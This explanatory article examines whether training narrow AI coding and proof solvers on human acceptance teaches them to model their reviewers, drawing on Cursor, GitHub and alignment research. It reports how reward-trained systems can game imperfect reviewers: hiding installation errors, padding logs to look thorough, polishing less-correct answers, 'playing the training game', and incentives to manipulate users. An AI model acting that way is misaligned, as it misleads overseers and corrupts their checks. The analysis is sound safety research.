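# Does training on human approval teach narrow AI systems to model people?

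## What is acceptance training, and what counts as modelling people?

Acceptance training adjusts an AI system so that people accept its outputs more often. Companies use it on some narrow solvers, which are AI systems for one technical domain, such as code, proofs or engineering design. A reviewer is a person whose decision to accept or reject an output feeds into training, and the record of that decision is an acceptance signal. A narrow solver trained on these signals may simply get better at its job, or it may also pick up information about its reviewers, even where the job has nothing to do with people.

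Code completion is an example of acceptance training. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If the model's confidence is high enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company turns those keystrokes into training data. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day. Cursor released a new version of the model to users, collected their responses and trained on them, and each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an accept rate 28% higher. These are the company's own figures, and the post includes no figure for how often the accepted code was correct.

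It also leaves open what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an open reproduction of Cursor's method, counts pressing Tab as an acceptance. Making any other edit, or letting ten seconds pass without pressing Tab, counts as a rejection. The rule therefore records the same rejection whether a programmer spots a bug or stops to answer the phone. RLinf's team did not have enough live users to train on, so in its experiment another language model, rather than human reviewers, scored the completions from 0 to 10. The average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, which is evidence that the training loop runs.

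### How a reward changes a system

Engineers call the trained system a policy, meaning a rule that turns a task into an output. For Tab, the task is the current state of the programmer's code and the output is either a suggestion or nothing. The rule involves chance, so the same code can lead to different suggestions. Training gives each output a number, called the reward, then makes outputs with high rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely.

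In symbols, let π(a|s,θ) be the probability that a policy with internal settings θ gives output a in situation s, and let R(s,a) be the reward. The change in θ that raises the average reward J fastest is

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇log π(a|s,θ) · R(s,a) ]

where E is an average over situations and outputs. The first factor in the brackets is the direction in which to move the settings to make output a more likely. The reward decides whether training moves the settings that way or the opposite way, and how far. The formula holds only for outputs that came from the current version of the policy, which is why Cursor has to keep putting new versions in front of users.

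Jain's team illustrates the reward with a simplified scheme. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, showing it earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average. Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance therefore gains 0.15, while showing one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the policy does better by showing nothing. The best policy shows a suggestion exactly when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. (Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on jumps to other places in the code.) The programmer affects this calculation only through the reward, which doesn't record who pressed the key or why.

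### Two routes for human judgement

For Tab, the human decision is itself the reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the same direct method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands over many steps. Cursor converts users' responses to the agent's work into rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours.

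The other route goes through a reward model, a separate model that developers train to predict human judgements and then use to score outputs. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It usually starts with pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of mostly human-written text and code. People then judge samples of the model's output. Casper and colleagues write each judgement as y = f(H, x, ε), where H is the human, x the output and ε random noise. The reward model is trained to reproduce those judgements. Finally, the developers train the policy, the model whose outputs are being scored, to score well with the reward model, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this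 last stage as slowly updating the policy's weights in response to the reward model's scores. During this stage, the policy gets its feedback from the reward model rather than directly from people.

Dong (2024), in *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors*, describes this second route in code completion at Augment Code. Chatbot developers often ask people to choose between two answers side by side. Dong argues that this would interrupt a programmer at work, and that hand-labelling is impractical because a person might need a day to understand a large codebase well enough to label one example. Augment instead recorded how its own developers and some volunteers changed their code during normal work, trained a reward model on those records, and trained the completion model against it. The company says that, on its internal benchmark, this improved the model about as much as doubling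 its size would. Dong does not say which behaviours counted as approval.

The training route matters to whether a system models people. A reward model is an identifiable component designed to predict human judgement. The direct route has no such component, so a predictor of human judgement would have to form inside the policy, where it would be much harder to detect.

A lot of training for code involves no human reviewer. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, covers rewards that come from running the code, from similarity to a reference solution and from learned preferences. Running the code is often impractical for completion, since a fragment seldom runs by itself. Even learned preferences don't always come from a human judge. CoLT, a training framework in the survey, builds its preference pairs automatically from reference code. GitHub uses a large reasoning model to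 grade suggestions from the part of its Copilot assistant that predicts a programmer's next edit. GitHub's staff keep revising the grading criteria, so human judgement enters through them. Acceptance still matters at the end, when GitHub compares candidate models in live tests that track how often developers accept or hide the suggestions. It tested nearly thirty candidates over one summer and found none strong enough to replace the model already in use.

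### What a human model is

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant, uses the term "human model" for two kinds of model. The first is learned from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, observed behaviour or approval, or from the processes that produce those expressions. The second represents some other aspect of human thought or behaviour, even if nobody intends it to capture what people want.

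They also separate people's actual preferences, meaning what people want on reflection, from the procedures that evaluate those preferences. The procedures are stand-ins, such as approval or what looks good to someone with limited time and information. Human models belong with the procedures. Their example is a model that predicts very accurately whether people would say yes or no to descriptions of various outcomes, but still predicts only their answers, not their actual preferences. Casper and colleagues make the same distinction when they point out that a reward model learns from approval, not from a true rating of how desirable the output is, so the policy can exploit the difference. For Tab, the distinction is between code that does what the programmer needs and code the programmer accepts by pressing the key.

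Kumar and Garrabrant wrote about future general-purpose systems and designs that use human models on purpose, partly because they thought such models would make human checks on a system's work less independent. The developers of a narrow solver may not intend to model anyone, so a somewhat wider definition suits it better, in which a human model is anything inside a system that carries information about how people judge, think or behave.

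Under a definition that wide, it may be impossible to build a system with no trace of people in it. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this in a passage on what they call implicit human models. A transit system is for human passengers, so the task of designing one already contains information about people. They argue that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them, especially if the designers tuned the puzzles to stand in for problems that people care about. The same would apply to a theorem prover, because someone chose which theorems were worth proving. That choice reflects the person's interests even if a computer checks every proof and no reviewer ever sees one. Kumar and Garrabrant describe the amount of information only as "at least a little" and do not try to measure it.

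### Four levels of human modelling

If nearly everything contains some information about people, it is more useful to ask how much and what kind. The scale below is this reference's own.

| Level | Name | What the system contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shaped output | Outputs reflect reviewers' tastes, but nothing inside the system tracks the reviewers |
| 2 | Acceptance predictor | An internal estimate of how likely a reviewer is to accept an output |
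| 3 | Reviewer model | An internal representation of who is reviewing or what they check, which changes the output |
| 4 | Psychological model | A representation of people's beliefs, attention and reactions that could be of use outside the task |

GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a likely case of shaped output. GitHub first optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and later concluded that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. Programmers presumably accept short suggestions more readily because they can check them at a glance. A system can learn to make short suggestions without representing that reason.

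Copilot also provides an example of an acceptance predictor. Jain's team reports that in 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found a small statistical model inside Copilot that computed a score from 11 inputs, including the programming language and the characters just before the cursor. If the score fell below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. The team's best guess is that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. Another input was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, which is a small fact about that particular person, so the filter already leans towards a reviewer model. Jain's team supposes that Tab's model has formed a similar estimate of acceptance internally, but the post reports no attempt to look for it.

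A system with a fuller model of its reviewers would behave differently with different people. GitHub found that some developers thought its next-edit feature was too eager while others wanted it to step in more often. It says it is exploring a version that adapts to each developer based on which suggestions they accept, dismiss or ignore. That version would have to keep some representation of the developer, but a system could adapt to a group without one. Jackson and colleagues are looking at ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. If Cursor did this by training a separate version on each organisation's responses, each version could produce outputs that suit its own reviewers without containing anything about who they are.

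The line between a reviewer model and a psychological model is harder to draw. *Mind Modeling* (2026), a paper on personalised AI, contrasts systems that predict a user's behaviour with systems that hold explicit, revisable hypotheses about the user's beliefs, goals, emotions and knowledge, and treat the behaviour as evidence for them. A record that a developer rejects code without tests is a reviewer model. A hypothesis that the developer distrusts the assistant after a bad experience last week, and will read the next change line by line, is a psychological model. That hypothesis would still be useful in a conversation about something else.

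The nearest thing to this in coding is *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which pairs a coding agent with a second agent whose only job is to model the developer. After each session, the second agent adds the developer's intent, emotional states and preferences to a profile that the coding agent can consult. On a benchmark with simulated users, the pair solved 59.7% of tasks, against 18.1% for the coding agent alone. The benchmark gives vague instructions and puts the user's preferences in past sessions, so it favours a system with a memory of the user. In a three-week trial, 17 professional developers accepted 86% of the second agent's suggestions in full or in part. Those suggestions mostly reflected a reviewer model, such as advice to add tests or keep an edit small. The record of emotional states is closer to a psychological model. The researchers designed the system to collect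 this information, so the results show that it can be valuable to a coding system, but not whether acceptance training alone would lead a system to gather it.

### Why one question gets several answers

Whether Cursor's Tab models people depends on what level of modelling is meant. Its outputs almost certainly reflect its users' tastes, since that is the purpose of the training. It probably contains some estimate of whether a user will accept a suggestion, though Cursor has published no test of this. It is unknown whether Tab distinguishes one programmer from another, and Cursor's account gives no sign that it has a psychological model of its users.

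Behaviour alone can mislead about how far a system models people. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer at one point began asking users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward never penalised it for code it had not written. The rate of editing would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward. Asking these questions looks like tact, but it requires only some indication of which edits are likely to go badly, not any idea of what the user thinks about being asked.

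The levels also carry different risks. A system with shaped outputs may produce work that is short, bland or padded. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about manipulation mainly at the top of the scale. They argue that a system with a good psychological model of people can deceive them much more easily, because it can use the model to infer what mistakes they will make and what they will overlook.

There are two views of how far up this scale acceptance training pushes a narrow solver. One is that the reviewers decide the reward, so anything that helps predict their decisions is worth representing, including their habits and blind spots. On this view, a solver with enough training will come to represent its reviewers even if it works only on pure mathematics. The other view is that a yes or no carries too little information to teach a solver anything rich about people, so it learns only which outputs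 tend to pass, and perhaps how likely each one is to pass. Someone could consistently accept the first argument for acceptance predictors and the second for psychological models, so the two views disagree most directly about reviewer models.

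## Why would rewarding accepted work teach a solver about the people who accept it?

The case for expecting acceptance training to produce human models is a chain of five steps, and each step fails under certain conditions.

1. Whether a reviewer accepts an output depends partly on its quality and partly on the reviewer, who has limited time, particular tastes and gaps in knowledge. This fails if a machine gives the verdict, or if the reviewer can check everything that matters.
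2. Acceptance training makes a solver's outputs more acceptable. This fails if the training is very light, or if another reward, such as passing tests, outweighs acceptance.
3. Where acceptance and quality part, the policy that wins the most acceptance depends on the reviewer. This fails if the same outputs would win with any reviewer.
4. A policy that depends on the reviewer carries information about the reviewer. This hardly ever fails, but the information may amount to a single fact.
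5. A compact way to carry that information is a model of the reviewer. This fails if there is so little information that a few fixed habits can carry it.

Formal mathematics is the clearest case in which rewarding accepted work would not teach a solver about people, because acceptance does not depend on them. A program called a proof assistant checks every line of a formal proof against fixed rules, and the result is the same whoever wrote the proof or wants to use it. In the *Appendices* to a 2022 essay on advanced AI, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra considers requiring a system to back its claims with proofs or demonstrations. She expects this to work well in mathematics and physics, where such evidence is unusually easy to produce and decisive. In economics, policy and parts of biology, evaluators have to interpret less conclusive evidence and have more room to be wrong. Code falls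 somewhere in between, because tests can settle whether a function returns the right values, but not whether another programmer will find it easy to maintain.

Taking reviewers out of training does not completely remove their influence. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that developers who spot a flawed output will probably reject it and debug the system that produced it. After several rounds, the surviving versions tend to produce outputs that fool the developers. They call this outer-loop optimisation and think it is weaker than training directly on human judgement, which applies the pressure much more often. Even a prover whose only reward comes from a proof assistant could be under a little of this pressure if its developers choose between versions by reading the proofs.

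### How a less correct style can win

Suppose a solver can write its answers in a plain style or a polished one. Polishing takes some effort away from the problem, so polished answers are correct less often, but their mistakes are harder for the reviewer to spot.

| | Plain style | Polished style |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 60% |
| Accepted when correct | 90% | 95% |
| Accepted when wrong | 30% | 60% |
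| Accepted overall | 72% | 81% |
| Correct among accepted answers | 87.5% | about 70% |

The overall rate for the plain style is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. For the polished style it is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.81.

Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for each accepted answer and 0 for each rejected one. If the solver uses the polished style in a fraction q of its answers, its average reward is 0.72(1 − q) + 0.81q = 0.72 + 0.09q, which is highest when every answer is polished. A solver that started out plain would raise its acceptance rate by nine percentage points and lower its rate of correct answers by ten. Developers who tracked only acceptance would see an improvement.

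The solver has only picked up a habit, which requires no model of the reviewer, so this is shaped output, the lowest of the four levels. But the habit does depend on the reviewer. Let w be the chance that the reviewer accepts a wrong answer in the polished style. That style is then accepted at a rate of 0.57 + 0.4w, which exceeds 0.72 only if w is above 0.375. Someone who knew the other figures and saw that the trained solver always used the polished style could infer that w is above 0.375, but could learn nothing more about the reviewer from the policy.

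Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a good-looking output is better evidence of a good output when the system that produced it doesn't model humans. They compare a system that does model humans to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, so that rising scores become weaker evidence of how well the student knows the subject. In the example, the bottom row of the table shows that an accepted answer is correct 87.5% of the time before training and about 70% of the time afterwards. The reviewer's approval is weaker evidence after training, even though the solver contains no model of the reviewer.

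### When reviewers see only part of the work

The two styles are an invented case, but the result is more general. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed training in which people compare pieces of work without seeing everything the system did. The reviewer sees an observation o, such as a log, and forms a belief B(s′|o) about each course of events s′ that could have produced it. If V(s′) is the true value of a course of events, the reviewer values the work at

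V_obs = Σ B(s′|o) · V(s′)

where the sum runs over all the possible courses of events. This is how good the work looks to someone who has seen only o. The reviewer usually picks the work that looks better but sometimes slips, most often when the two look about equally good.

Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons of this kind, the policy that scores best in training is the one with the highest average V_obs, which may not have the highest average V. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the reviewer sees. Random slips average out over many comparisons, but mistaken beliefs don't, because they tilt the comparisons the same way every time.

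Lang and colleagues' main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees a log without errors can't tell whether the assistant left the system alone or tried the installation, failed and hid the failure. If the user reads clean logs optimistically, training teaches the assistant to hide errors. In another case, the assistant clutters the log with detail that makes its work look thorough. They prove that a policy which is best by V_obs but isn't truly best must appear to achieve more than it does, sacrifice some real performance to make a good impression, or both.

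The same mathematics shows when acceptance would match quality. If the reviewer sees everything, V_obs equals V, and enough comparisons will identify the best policy. A reviewer who knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about it would also give correct feedback on average, even without looking at the work, though Lang and colleagues describe this as unrealistic. Programmers reviewing code usually fall far short of both conditions, especially when the changes are long.

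This work supports the claim that imperfect reviewers distort training, but not any stronger claim about modeling people. Its definitions compare how good the work looks with how good it is, so a policy can meet them without representing anyone's beliefs. Hiding errors earns reward because of what the user believes, but a policy that hides errors out of habit earns the same reward. Lang and colleagues also assume a single reviewer whose preferences stay fixed, which rules out any advantage from adapting to different people.

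### The gain from knowing the reviewer

A solver with many reviewers could do better by giving each of them what that person tends to accept. Let a(x,h) be the chance that reviewer h accepts output x. The gain from knowing the reviewer is

G = E_h[max_x a(x,h)] − max_x E_h[a(x,h)]

where E_h is an average over the people who might be reviewing. In the first term, the solver chooses the best output for each reviewer. In the second, it has to choose one output for all of them. G is the difference, and it is the most extra acceptance the solver could win by adapting.

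Suppose two reviewers are equally likely to judge an output. One accepts style A 90% of the time and style B 50% of the time, and the other does the reverse. A solver that can't tell them apart gets 70% of its outputs accepted whichever style it uses, while one that can gets 90% accepted by using the style each reviewer prefers, so G is 20 points. A solver with a partial clue that lets it guess the reviewer correctly three times in four gets 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80% accepted, so it achieves half the possible gain.

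G shrinks when one kind of reviewer dominates. If the reviewer who likes style A judges nine outputs in ten, a solver that always uses A gets 86% of its outputs accepted, and adapting to the reviewer would add only four points. G is zero when reviewers agree on which output is best, even if some are much stricter than others. Suppose one reviewer accepts 90% of outputs in style A and 70% in style B, and a stricter one accepts 50% and 30%. Style A is the best choice for both, so the solver gains nothing by knowing who is reviewing.

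A programmer's strictness does matter when the solver can choose to show nothing, as Cursor's Tab can. Under the simplified reward from Jain's team, a suggestion with probability p of being accepted earns p − 0.25 on average. If half of programmers would accept a given suggestion 60% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, showing it to everyone earns an average of 0.15 per programmer. Showing it only to the first half earns 0.175, still averaged over all programmers. This small gain comes entirely from telling strict programmers from lenient ones.

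G is zero when a proof assistant judges the work, because a(x,h) is the same for every h. G is also zero when one fixed reviewer judges everything, because there are no other reviewers to distinguish, but the solver still learns that reviewer's errors. In the example of the plain and polished styles, G is zero, yet training lowers correctness by ten points. The drop shows up in the acceptance-correctness gap, the difference between how often outputs are accepted and how often they are correct, which grows from 2 points to 21. A developer would have to measure both G and the gap, because G can be low even when the gap is large.

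G probably varies a lot between products. A tool that serves programmers at many companies has users with conflicting habits. At a single company with a detailed style guide, reviewers probably agree more often about which version of a change is best, so the solver gains less from working out who will read it.

### How a solver could find out who is reviewing

A solver can act on a difference between reviewers only if something it observes gives a clue to who is judging. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed a method for analysing such cases using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, one point stands for the system's decision, another for its reward, and the rest for other facts about the world. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow from a fact to the decision means the system can observe that fact before deciding.

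In these diagrams, a fact has value of information if the system could earn a higher expected reward by observing it. G is the value of information of the reviewer's identity for a solver that starts with no clue to it. There is a response incentive on a fact if every optimal policy would change its decision after some change in that fact, even if the system never observes the fact directly. This requires a causal path from the fact to the decision, and the path has to carry information that helps earn the reward.

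Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a university that uses a system to predict applicants' grades. The system sees each applicant's high school but not their race. In the example, race affects which school a student attended, and the school's quality affects grades. The best predictions therefore vary with race, although the system has no record of it. Race has no value of information here, because seeing it would not improve the predictions once the system sees the school.

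A solver that writes code may never see a reviewer's name, but it sees the project's existing code, with the naming habits, comments and past corrections that the reviewer left there. If these indicate what the reviewer will accept, the policy that earns the most reward will use them to fit its code to that reviewer. The name might then add no useful information, so a company that removed reviewers' names from the training data could still end up with a solver that adapts to individual reviewers.

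The diagrams can also represent a system that gains by changing people. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. It requires a path from the system's decision, through the thing it changes, to its reward. In their example, a system recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. Posts affect users' opinions, and opinions affect clicks. It may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, so the system could raise its reward by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

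When a solver's output goes to a human reviewer, it affects what the reviewer believes about the work, and that belief affects whether the reviewer accepts it. A clear explanation of a code change raises acceptance this way, and so does a misleading one.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives, because its diagrams record only which things affect which. The diagrams can show that a solver might gain from responding to its reviewers, but not whether the gain is one point or twenty. The analysis also describes optimal policies, while real training stops well short of the optimum, so a weak incentive may have no visible effect.

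### When carrying information requires a model

The solver could do everything described so far with habits and clues. Some theoretical work on general agents supports the further claim that it would come to contain a model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that a system which performs well across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. The closer the system is to optimal, the more accurate the model has to be. The proof recovers the model from the system's behaviour under these changes. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that can pursue many goals.

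Reviewers are part of the process that generates a solver's data. If a solver kept its accept rate when reviewers had less time, or when new reviewers had different standards, that would be some evidence that it had learned how reviewers decide. But the theorem applies only if the changes are varied enough, and a deployed solver may face few of them. Its developers may also retrain it whenever conditions change. Cursor retrains Tab so often that Tab could keep up with changes in its users' habits without having learned why they changed.

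It is also hard to infer what a solver represents internally from its behaviour. Theorists have long known that an agent whose choices meet certain rationality conditions behaves as if it had beliefs and goals. *General agents contain world models* warns that it may be possible to assign beliefs and goals even to a policy that acts completely at random, which plainly needs neither. Likewise, an observer could describe a solver that always polishes its answers as believing that its reviewer overrates polish. That description would predict the solver's outputs perfectly even though the solver had no such belief.

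Another reason to expect a solver to model its reviewers is that a model can take less space than a table of their preferences, depending on the number of reviewers and tasks. Suppose a solver handles 1,000 kinds of task for 50 reviewers whose tastes vary from task to task. Storing the best choice for every combination would take 50,000 entries, and many combinations would rarely come up in training. A short description of each reviewer, with some general rules for how tastes apply to tasks, would take much less space and also cover new tasks. In the example with two reviewers and two styles, a complete table has two entries, so a model would save nothing. Most narrow solvers probably fall between these extremes, and how far they can learn such descriptions also depends on how much information an acceptance signal carries.

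### Whether the task or the feedback matters more

In 2021, Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, debated how much the source of feedback matters. Shah argued that how much a system models humans depends mainly on its task, and much less on the feedback used to train it. On this view, a physics system trained with human feedback could know very little about people, while a system for sales or marketing would have to know a lot about them however its developers trained it. Garrabrant argued that human oversight brings in the richness of being human, even if the task avoids it.

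Shah restated Garrabrant's point as a difference between two kinds of feedback. Results feedback covers only the final output and can be fairly independent of humans. Process feedback also covers how the system got there. Shah thought there was probably no neat, human-independent standard for judging a process, so process feedback would contain information about people that the system would pick up. He suggested that it might multiply the amount of human information in a physics system by ten, a number he said he had made up. For a sales or marketing system, he guessed an increase of about 1%. He later said that he had started the conversation with a stronger claim because he had not appreciated this point.

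The two guesses are consistent if process feedback adds a similar amount of human information in both cases. A physics system that goes from 1 unit to 10 gains 9 units, which would add only 1% to a sales system that already had 900. Neither man could measure these units, so Shah's numbers indicate only a direction and a rough proportion. Garrabrant compared the idea to mutual information, a standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, but he didn't think it was the right test and suspected that nobody had yet worked out the right concept.

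The example of the two styles complicates the idea that feedback on results is safer. The reviewer in that example judges only the finished answer, but the reviewer's errors still get into the solver because the reviewer is a person who can't fully check the answer. Shah's argument works best where results are easy to verify, or where developers replace the human with an automatic check, an option he mentioned. His example of advanced science done without human modelling was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and laboratory measurements can test those predictions.

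For narrow solvers, it matters both who judges and what they judge. Tab gets results feedback on short edits that a programmer can read quickly. An agent that changes a dozen files also gets results feedback, but its changes take much longer to check, so reviewers may judge them by the summary, the formatting or a general impression of care. Process feedback on the same agent would add the reviewer's opinions about which files it should have opened first and how much it should have explained.

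Garrabrant suggested, while noting that he might be wrong, that the kind of oversight scheme he had in mind should work nearly as well on physics problems if well-intentioned aliens replaced the human overseers. For a narrow solver, asking whether equally expert aliens would accept the same outputs helps to separate these cases. They would accept the same formal proofs, but they would probably have different views on variable names, function length and how many comments a function needs. A solver trained on human opinions about these things has learned something about humans.

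Shah also thought that learning from people is so much easier than discovering good reasoning from scratch that developers would usually choose it, and that human feedback would have spread even if nobody had worried about AI safety. If he is right, few developers will avoid human judgement unless they have an easy-to-run automatic check. Garrabrant's remaining worry, about distinguishing a system that models people from one that manipulates them, is more relevant to the choice of training design.

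### Broad training and narrow solvers

The most ambitious version of the argument is about general systems. In *Without specific countermeasures*, the 2022 essay that contains the appendices, Cotra imagines a company that trains a single model on a wide range of tasks, including mathematics, games, programming, answering questions and business advice. The model first learns to predict text and other data, then to imitate people, and finally to earn rewards that come largely from human evaluators. Cotra calls this training method "human feedback on diverse tasks".

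Cotra argues that such a model would come to understand its evaluators very well. Their feedback can show it what they look for in an output, what they do and don't understand, and which biases they have. The model can also read about people and its own kind of training, and the company has commercial reasons to teach it about both. She compares it to a college student who knows how a professor's political views affect essay grades. Since evaluators make systematic errors, the model would sometimes get more reward by looking good than by being honest. She calls the resulting strategy "playing the training game" and expects that more careful evaluators would change its details but not eliminate it.

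Cotra considers the case of many evaluators in the *Appendices*. Some researchers hope that the errors of a varied group would cancel out, and she agrees that uncertainty about who is judging might often make the model behave more honestly. But she also thinks the model could pick up cues about what kind of person was likely to judge each output, and guess at their knowledge and politics. In the formula above, that model would be gaining G. Tactics that would work on almost everyone, such as flattery, contribute nothing to G because the model doesn't need to know who is judging to use them.

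A narrow solver meets only some of the conditions in this argument. It has an incentive to exploit reviewers' errors whenever a person judges work that they can't fully check, however narrow the task. Breadth adds the ability to reason about the evaluators and a reason to develop that ability. Cotra assumes a model with a robust understanding of the world and a talent for creative planning, and she explicitly sets aside systems that are highly competent in one fairly narrow domain. In the *Appendices* she adds that a system trained on a narrower range of situations might lose little by following simple rules based on what worked before. She also argues that a model that only has to predict wedding announcements in the New York Times could memorise them, while one that has to predict many kinds of text very accurately needs deeper principles, including some intuitive psychology.

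Narrow solvers meet Cotra's conditions to different degrees. A prover that learns only from whether a proof assistant accepts its proofs is far from meeting them. Tab is somewhat closer because people judge its outputs, but each judgement covers one small edit, which leaves little room for planning. A coding agent such as Cursor's Composer is closer still, because it answers written requests with longer pieces of work that users may not read in full. Although its job is narrow, its interactions with reviewers have much of the variety that her argument relies on.

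## Can a solver win acceptance without representing its reviewers?

Cursor considered building a separate model to predict whether a programmer would accept each of Tab's suggestions, which is probably what Copilot's filter did. Instead, it trained Tab itself on acceptance so that it would stop producing bad suggestions. Jain's team describes the result as a policy that targets a particular accept rate without explicitly modelling that rate. Tab therefore helps separate the claim that acceptance training favours outputs people accept, which is true almost by definition, from the claim that the trained system comes to represent those people, which needs its own argument.

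### What Tab needs to know

Under Cursor's simplified reward, showing a suggestion with probability p of being accepted has an expected reward of p − 0.25, which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. The best policy treats a suggestion with a 30% chance just like one with a 90% chance, so it only needs to know whether the chance is above 25%. If Tab could make several different suggestions, it would also need to know which has the best chance, but that requires only a ranking, not the probabilities themselves. On the four-level scale, this knowledge is an acceptance predictor at most, and it includes nothing about why a programmer accepts.

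The update rule for policies shows how Tab could learn this much and no more. Suppose that in a given situation a score z sets the chance s that Tab shows its suggestion, with s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). On average, a round of training changes z by an amount proportional to

s(1 − s)(p − 0.25)

The score rises if p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25% and falls if p is below it, so after enough training the policy almost always shows the suggestion or almost never does. From the same starting point, the score of a suggestion with an 85% chance climbs six times as fast as that of one with a 35% chance, but the policy eventually shows both almost always. Partway through training, the score depends on both the chance of acceptance and how often the suggestion has come up. A 35% suggestion that came up six times as often would have about the same score as the 85% one, so an engineer would be wrong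 to read the score as an estimate of acceptance.

A real network has to decide about code it has never seen, so it can't rely on a separate score for each situation. It needs features that carry over to new code, and an internal estimate of acceptance would be a convenient one. Jain guesses, without having tested it, that Tab has "presumably" learned such an estimate, or at least whether the probability of acceptance exceeds 25%, but the team writes that "we leave that up to the optimizer".

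Tab may have had most of what it needed to estimate acceptance before acceptance training began. It predicts the programmer's next edit, and programmers are more likely to accept an edit they were about to make. Jain's team points out that the code sometimes contains too little information to predict what the programmer will do next, and that Tab should then make no suggestion. A half-written line that needs only a closing bracket has one obvious continuation, while a blank line at the top of a new file has thousands. A policy can learn to distinguish these cases using only the code. Predicting a programmer's next edit is a small kind of human modelling, but it comes from Tab's task and would be there without any acceptance signal.

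Tab's 21% fewer suggestions and 28% higher accept rate are consistent with a policy that has mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. If a filter removed 21% of the old model's suggestions, and none that a programmer would have accepted, the accept rate would rise by about 27% (1/0.79 ≈ 1.27). Such a filter would account for nearly all of the improvement, but real filters make mistakes, so some of the new suggestions were probably better too. If the 28% is a relative increase and programmers met similar situations before and after, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main difference was that programmers had fewer bad suggestions to reject. These figures can't show which clues Tab used to decide which suggestions to withhold.

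### Whether a good controller has to be a model

There is an older argument that a system can't do a job like this well without a model. In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied regulators, devices that keep some outcome under control, as a thermostat does with temperature. They claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have matching structures. If this applied to a narrow solver, the solver would be the regulator, acceptance would be the outcome, and the system would include the reviewer. A solver that was good at winning acceptance would then have to be a model of its reviewer.

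The proof doesn't support so strong a conclusion, as *General agents contain world models*, the paper on agents with many goals, explains. Under several strong assumptions, Conant and Ashby show that a regulator which makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state with the same action. They interpret this fixed rule as a model of the system. But the rule could assign the same action to every state. A solver that polishes every answer follows such a rule, so it would count as a model of its reviewer even though nothing about the reviewer affects what it does.

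Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the title and summary of the original Good Regulator paper "the most misleading" he has seen on a mathematics paper. He argues that making a model usually means reconstructing the values of the system's variables, which a successful regulator doesn't have to do internally. He offers a modified theorem in which the best minimal regulator does have to build a model, because a bottleneck limits how much information it can use. The earlier example of 1,000 kinds of task and 50 reviewers is similar. Tab is under less pressure to build a model. Each time it decides, it has the code that indicates what a programmer is likely to accept, so it doesn't have to carry a description of that programmer between requests.

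Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that artificial life researchers have built many agents that do their tasks with apparently no model inside. They show that an observer can still interpret a successful regulator as having a model. This keeps the original intuition, but the model is now part of the observer's interpretation rather than the regulator. An observer could interpret a solver that has only simple habits in the same way.

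### Robustness to different reviewers

Richens and Everitt proved a stronger result, that agents which cope with enough changes to their environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The example of the plain and polished styles shows how the proof works. Suppose hurried reviewers accept 81% of polished answers and careful reviewers accept 65%, while both accept 72% of plain ones. If a fraction m of reviewers are hurried, polished answers are accepted at a rate of 0.65 + 0.16m, which exceeds the plain style's 0.72 when m is above about 44%.

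If the developers tell the solver the value of m and it adapts perfectly, an observer could vary m, find the point where the solver changes style, and work out how the two kinds of reviewer differ in their acceptance of polished answers. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such switching points to recover the whole causal structure behind the reward. If the solver may fall one percentage point short of the best accept rate, it could switch anywhere between 37.5% and 50%, so an observer would learn less precisely how the reviewers differ.

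The theorem applies only to an agent that does well, without retraining, under every change in a broad class covering all the variables in its environment, although the proof allows the agent to know what has changed. The best decision must also depend on conditions, which is true in the example but false for a prover whose proofs go to a proof assistant. Tab keeps up with its users through retraining, which the theorem doesn't cover.

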